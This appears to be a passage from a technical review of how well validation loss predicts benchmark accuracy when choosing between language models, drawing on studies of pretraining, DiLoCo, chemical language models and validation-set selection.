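After eight passes over the support data, a Qwen model trained at a constant learning rate had a slightly lower validation loss than one trained with a decaying rate (0.13 against 0.14), but it scored much lower on IFEval (0.15 against 0.39) and also did worse on the support task.

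### Pretraining runs that fall on one curve

The strongest evidence in favour of validation loss comes from pretraining runs across a wide range of model sizes and amounts of data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found a close match between loss and task results in models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, trained on fresh text, repeated text and machine-written paraphrases. Plotted against loss, average accuracy on five tests, including HellaSwag and the reading test SQuAD, followed one curve, and bits per byte on the answers to harder tests, such as GSM8K, followed another.

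These runs were very different. The paper's fitted scaling law implies that even with unlimited data, the smallest model's loss would be about 3.3 and the largest model's about 2.0. A curve across that range shows that a large fall in loss brings better results, whichever of the three kinds of data produced it, but it doesn't show that a fall of 0.01 does.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of eight ways to train a small model covers a narrower range of losses, from 3.792 to 4.000. Seven of the models used data augmentation, which alters the training text, for example by replacing some tokens at random. All seven had lower loss than the baseline, and their average accuracy was 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points higher. But in the 21 possible pairs of these seven models, the one with lower loss was more accurate in 12 and less accurate in 7, with 2 ties.

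Even the comparison with the baseline depends on one small test. The most accurate model beat the baseline by an average of 2.3 points over five tests, and 2.0 of those points came from COPA, a set of 100 questions about cause and effect. Without COPA, one of the seven augmented models scores below the baseline.

Validation loss has also tracked benchmark scores across model designs. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) compared several attention mechanisms in models with 2.5 billion parameters, and those with lower validation loss generally scored higher on benchmarks. The paper gives 0.786 as both the correlation and its square, so the correlation is either 0.79 or 0.89.

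*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a broader result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that pretraining loss tracked ability across sizes, settings, designs and tokenizers as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. The pattern doesn't always hold, because Nakamura and colleagues' sparser models got worse at mathematics on the same data. But it suggests that changes in data are a common reason why loss ranks models wrongly.

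### A strong correlation can say little about two close models

Loss can correlate strongly with accuracy across many models and still be nearly useless for a particular choice between models, as an invented example shows. Suppose the models' losses have a standard deviation of 0.30, and expected accuracy rises by 0.2 percentage points for each 0.01 fall in loss. Each model's accuracy also varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 2 points, about the sampling error of a 600-question test at 60% accuracy.

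The variation in loss then produces a standard deviation of 6 points in accuracy, so the correlation is

−6 / √(6² + 2²) = −0.95

For two models whose losses differ by d, the expected difference in accuracy is 20d points. The random part of the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. These two values give the chance that the model with the lower loss scores higher.

| Difference in loss | Expected difference in accuracy | Chance that the lower-loss model scores higher |
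|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 points | 53% |
| 0.05 | 1 point | 64% |
| 0.10 | 2 points | 76% |
| 0.30 | 6 points | 98% |

If a developer studied only models whose losses had a standard deviation of 0.03, the correlation would be −0.29, even though the relationship between loss and accuracy is the same. Much of the disagreement between studies could therefore come from differences in the range of losses they cover.

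Averaging scores over 16 tests with independent errors reduces the random variation from 2 points to 0.5, and a model whose loss is lower by 0.05 then has the higher average score 92% of the time. But the average can hide a real decline on one test, just as average loss can.

The example doesn't show whether the loss or the test is wrong when they rank models differently. If the 2 points of variation come entirely from the choice of questions, a longer test would rank the models the same way as the loss, but if they reflect real differences between models with equal loss, a longer test would only measure those differences more precisely.

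### Predicting single tasks

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether accuracy on each of 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues improved smoothly and predictably as validation loss fell. It did on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, results got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

The 39% figure measures how often researchers could predict a task's scores with a simple formula, which is harder than picking the better of two models. Loss therefore did not necessarily rank models wrongly on the other 61% of tasks. For example, if accuracy stays near chance and then jumps, nobody can extrapolate the jump from small models, but models with lower loss may still never score worse.

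Small changes to an experiment also altered the pattern. As loss decreased, accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, fluctuated in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved smoothly in another study, which used a different number of answer choices. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models' losses were too similar. The trend was clearer among Gadre and colleagues' models, which covered a wider range of losses.

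The choice of validation text can reverse a comparison between training sets. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, two large collections of mostly or entirely web text, by testing them on conversational questions. The RedPajama models seemed to do better at a given loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do better when it was measured on program code. A model trained on C4 predicts C4 well, so its loss there overstates its general ability.

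### A training method that raised both loss and accuracy

Loss can mislead even when the text and the model's design stay the same. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models repeatedly on a fixed set of text. The paper tested DiLoCo, a method in which several copies of a model train separately for a while before combining their changes. The table shows the longest runs, all with 5,722 training steps. The batch size is the number of text sequences in each step.

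| Training | Validation loss | HellaSwag accuracy | HellaSwag bits per byte | Average accuracy, eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, batch of 512 | 3.091 | 40.7% | 0.898 | 45.7% |
| Ordinary, batch of 1,024 | 3.122 | 43.2% | 0.904 | 45.6% |
| DiLoCo, batch of 1,024 | 3.128 | 45.8% | 0.903 | 47.0% |

The model with the lowest loss was the least accurate on HellaSwag by a clear margin. The 0.037 difference in loss between the first and last rows is too large to come from the choice of training text. When ordinary runs were repeated on three different samples of text, the standard deviation of the loss was only 0.0002 to 0.003.

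Min reports the best of four DiLoCo configurations separately for each measure, which makes DiLoCo's accuracy look somewhat better than it is. The reversal still holds, because 3.128 is the lowest loss of the four, so the most accurate configuration's loss was at least that high. Min found DiLoCo promising but inconclusive, and calls it one of the few settings in which loss and task results consistently led to different choices.

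### Chemical language models

The clearest contrary evidence comes from models that read molecules written as strings of symbols. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained such models to fill in hidden symbols, then used them to predict 36 molecular properties. They increased model size, the amount of data and the length of training, one at a time, and validation loss fell with each increase.

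Larger models usually predicted properties better too. More data helped at first, but results stopped improving or got slightly worse after about 2.7 billion tokens. Training length was the factor most weakly linked to results. The researchers saved 17 checkpoints of one model over four passes through the data and trained linear probes on each. On 26 of the 36 tasks, the checkpoints with lower loss tended to do worse. Performance peaked before the end of the first pass.

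The loss also fell on the molecules in the tests, so unfamiliar molecules don't explain this. The model got better at filling in hidden symbols in those molecules while its activations became less useful for predicting their properties. Fine-tuning the whole model reduced the problem, so that the results levelled off early instead of clearly falling.

The 26 tasks are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all the checkpoints came from a single pretraining run and 24 of the tasks were closely related quantum-chemistry measurements. Still, a developer who picked the last checkpoint by its loss would have used four times the necessary computation for little or no benefit. Choosing by flatness would not have helped, since it kept improving along with the loss while results stalled or declined. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing checkpoints on a small validation set from the intended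 task.

### Task loss on correct answers

Measuring loss on correct answers removes much of the irrelevant text from the average. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested this on code-generating models. Across checkpoints, loss on example solutions to each programming task tracked the model's results more closely than training loss or loss on general held-out data did. Checkpoints from one run are a fairly easy test, because loss and results both tend to improve as training continues.

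Krajewski and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer accounted for over 95% of the variation in benchmark accuracy across their runs (R² above 0.95), but those runs covered a wide range of sizes. In Min's comparison, the ordinary model with a batch of 512 had the best bits per byte on HellaSwag answers and the worst accuracy. Bits per byte leaves out the probabilities of the wrong endings. On multiple-choice tests, the gap in probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong one would be closer to what accuracy measures.

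### Loss on separate kinds of text

Many developers don't have reference answers for every task their model should do, but they can choose better validation text. The Russian company Yandex did this for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a mixture-of-experts model. Yandex first measured loss on documents held out from the training data, and the ranking by this loss agreed with the ranking by average benchmark score only 42% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% with a selected set of web text, 93% with benchmark material and 94% with code.

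If these percentages count pairs of runs, the original validation set ranked them less accurately than random guessing would. The high figures may be somewhat inflated, because trying several validation sets and keeping those that agree with the benchmarks favours sets that agree by luck. Testing the chosen sets on new runs would show how much of the improvement carries over.

The choice of validation text raised the learning rate that the developers predicted would be best from 0.00051 to 0.00082, though the second figure has an uncertainty of 0.00021. Small differences in loss also coincided with useful gains. One change to the attention layers lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by two to six points. But the developers kept this change, so it doesn't show how often a similar fall in loss brought no benefit.

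### Predicting accuracy directly

Krajewski and colleagues' formula for accuracy skips loss altogether. For multiple-choice tests, they first correct for guessing:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

A model that gets 40% on a four-choice test, where guessing gives about 25%, has an accuracy of 0.20 after correcting for guessing. Predicting the accuracy of larger models directly from the training budget gave an average error of 1.5 percentage points. Predicting task loss first and then converting it to accuracy gave errors of 4.4 to 4.7 points. The researchers attribute these larger errors to mistakes in the first step carrying over into the second.

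The direct method needs models that already do better than chance, so the researchers left out runs that scored less than five points above chance. It also needs a new series of runs for each data mixture. When the researchers trained on C4 alone, accuracy on general questions still followed the formula, but accuracy on code and mathematics stayed near chance. A formula fitted to one training recipe can't be used to predict whether another recipe would do better at the same budget.

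The simplest alternative for comparing two finished models is a larger test. If both models are about 50% accurate and answer different questions, each needs about 20,000 questions for a difference of one percentage point to equal two standard errors. If they answer the same questions, and exactly one model is right on 20% of them, about 8,000 questions are enough.
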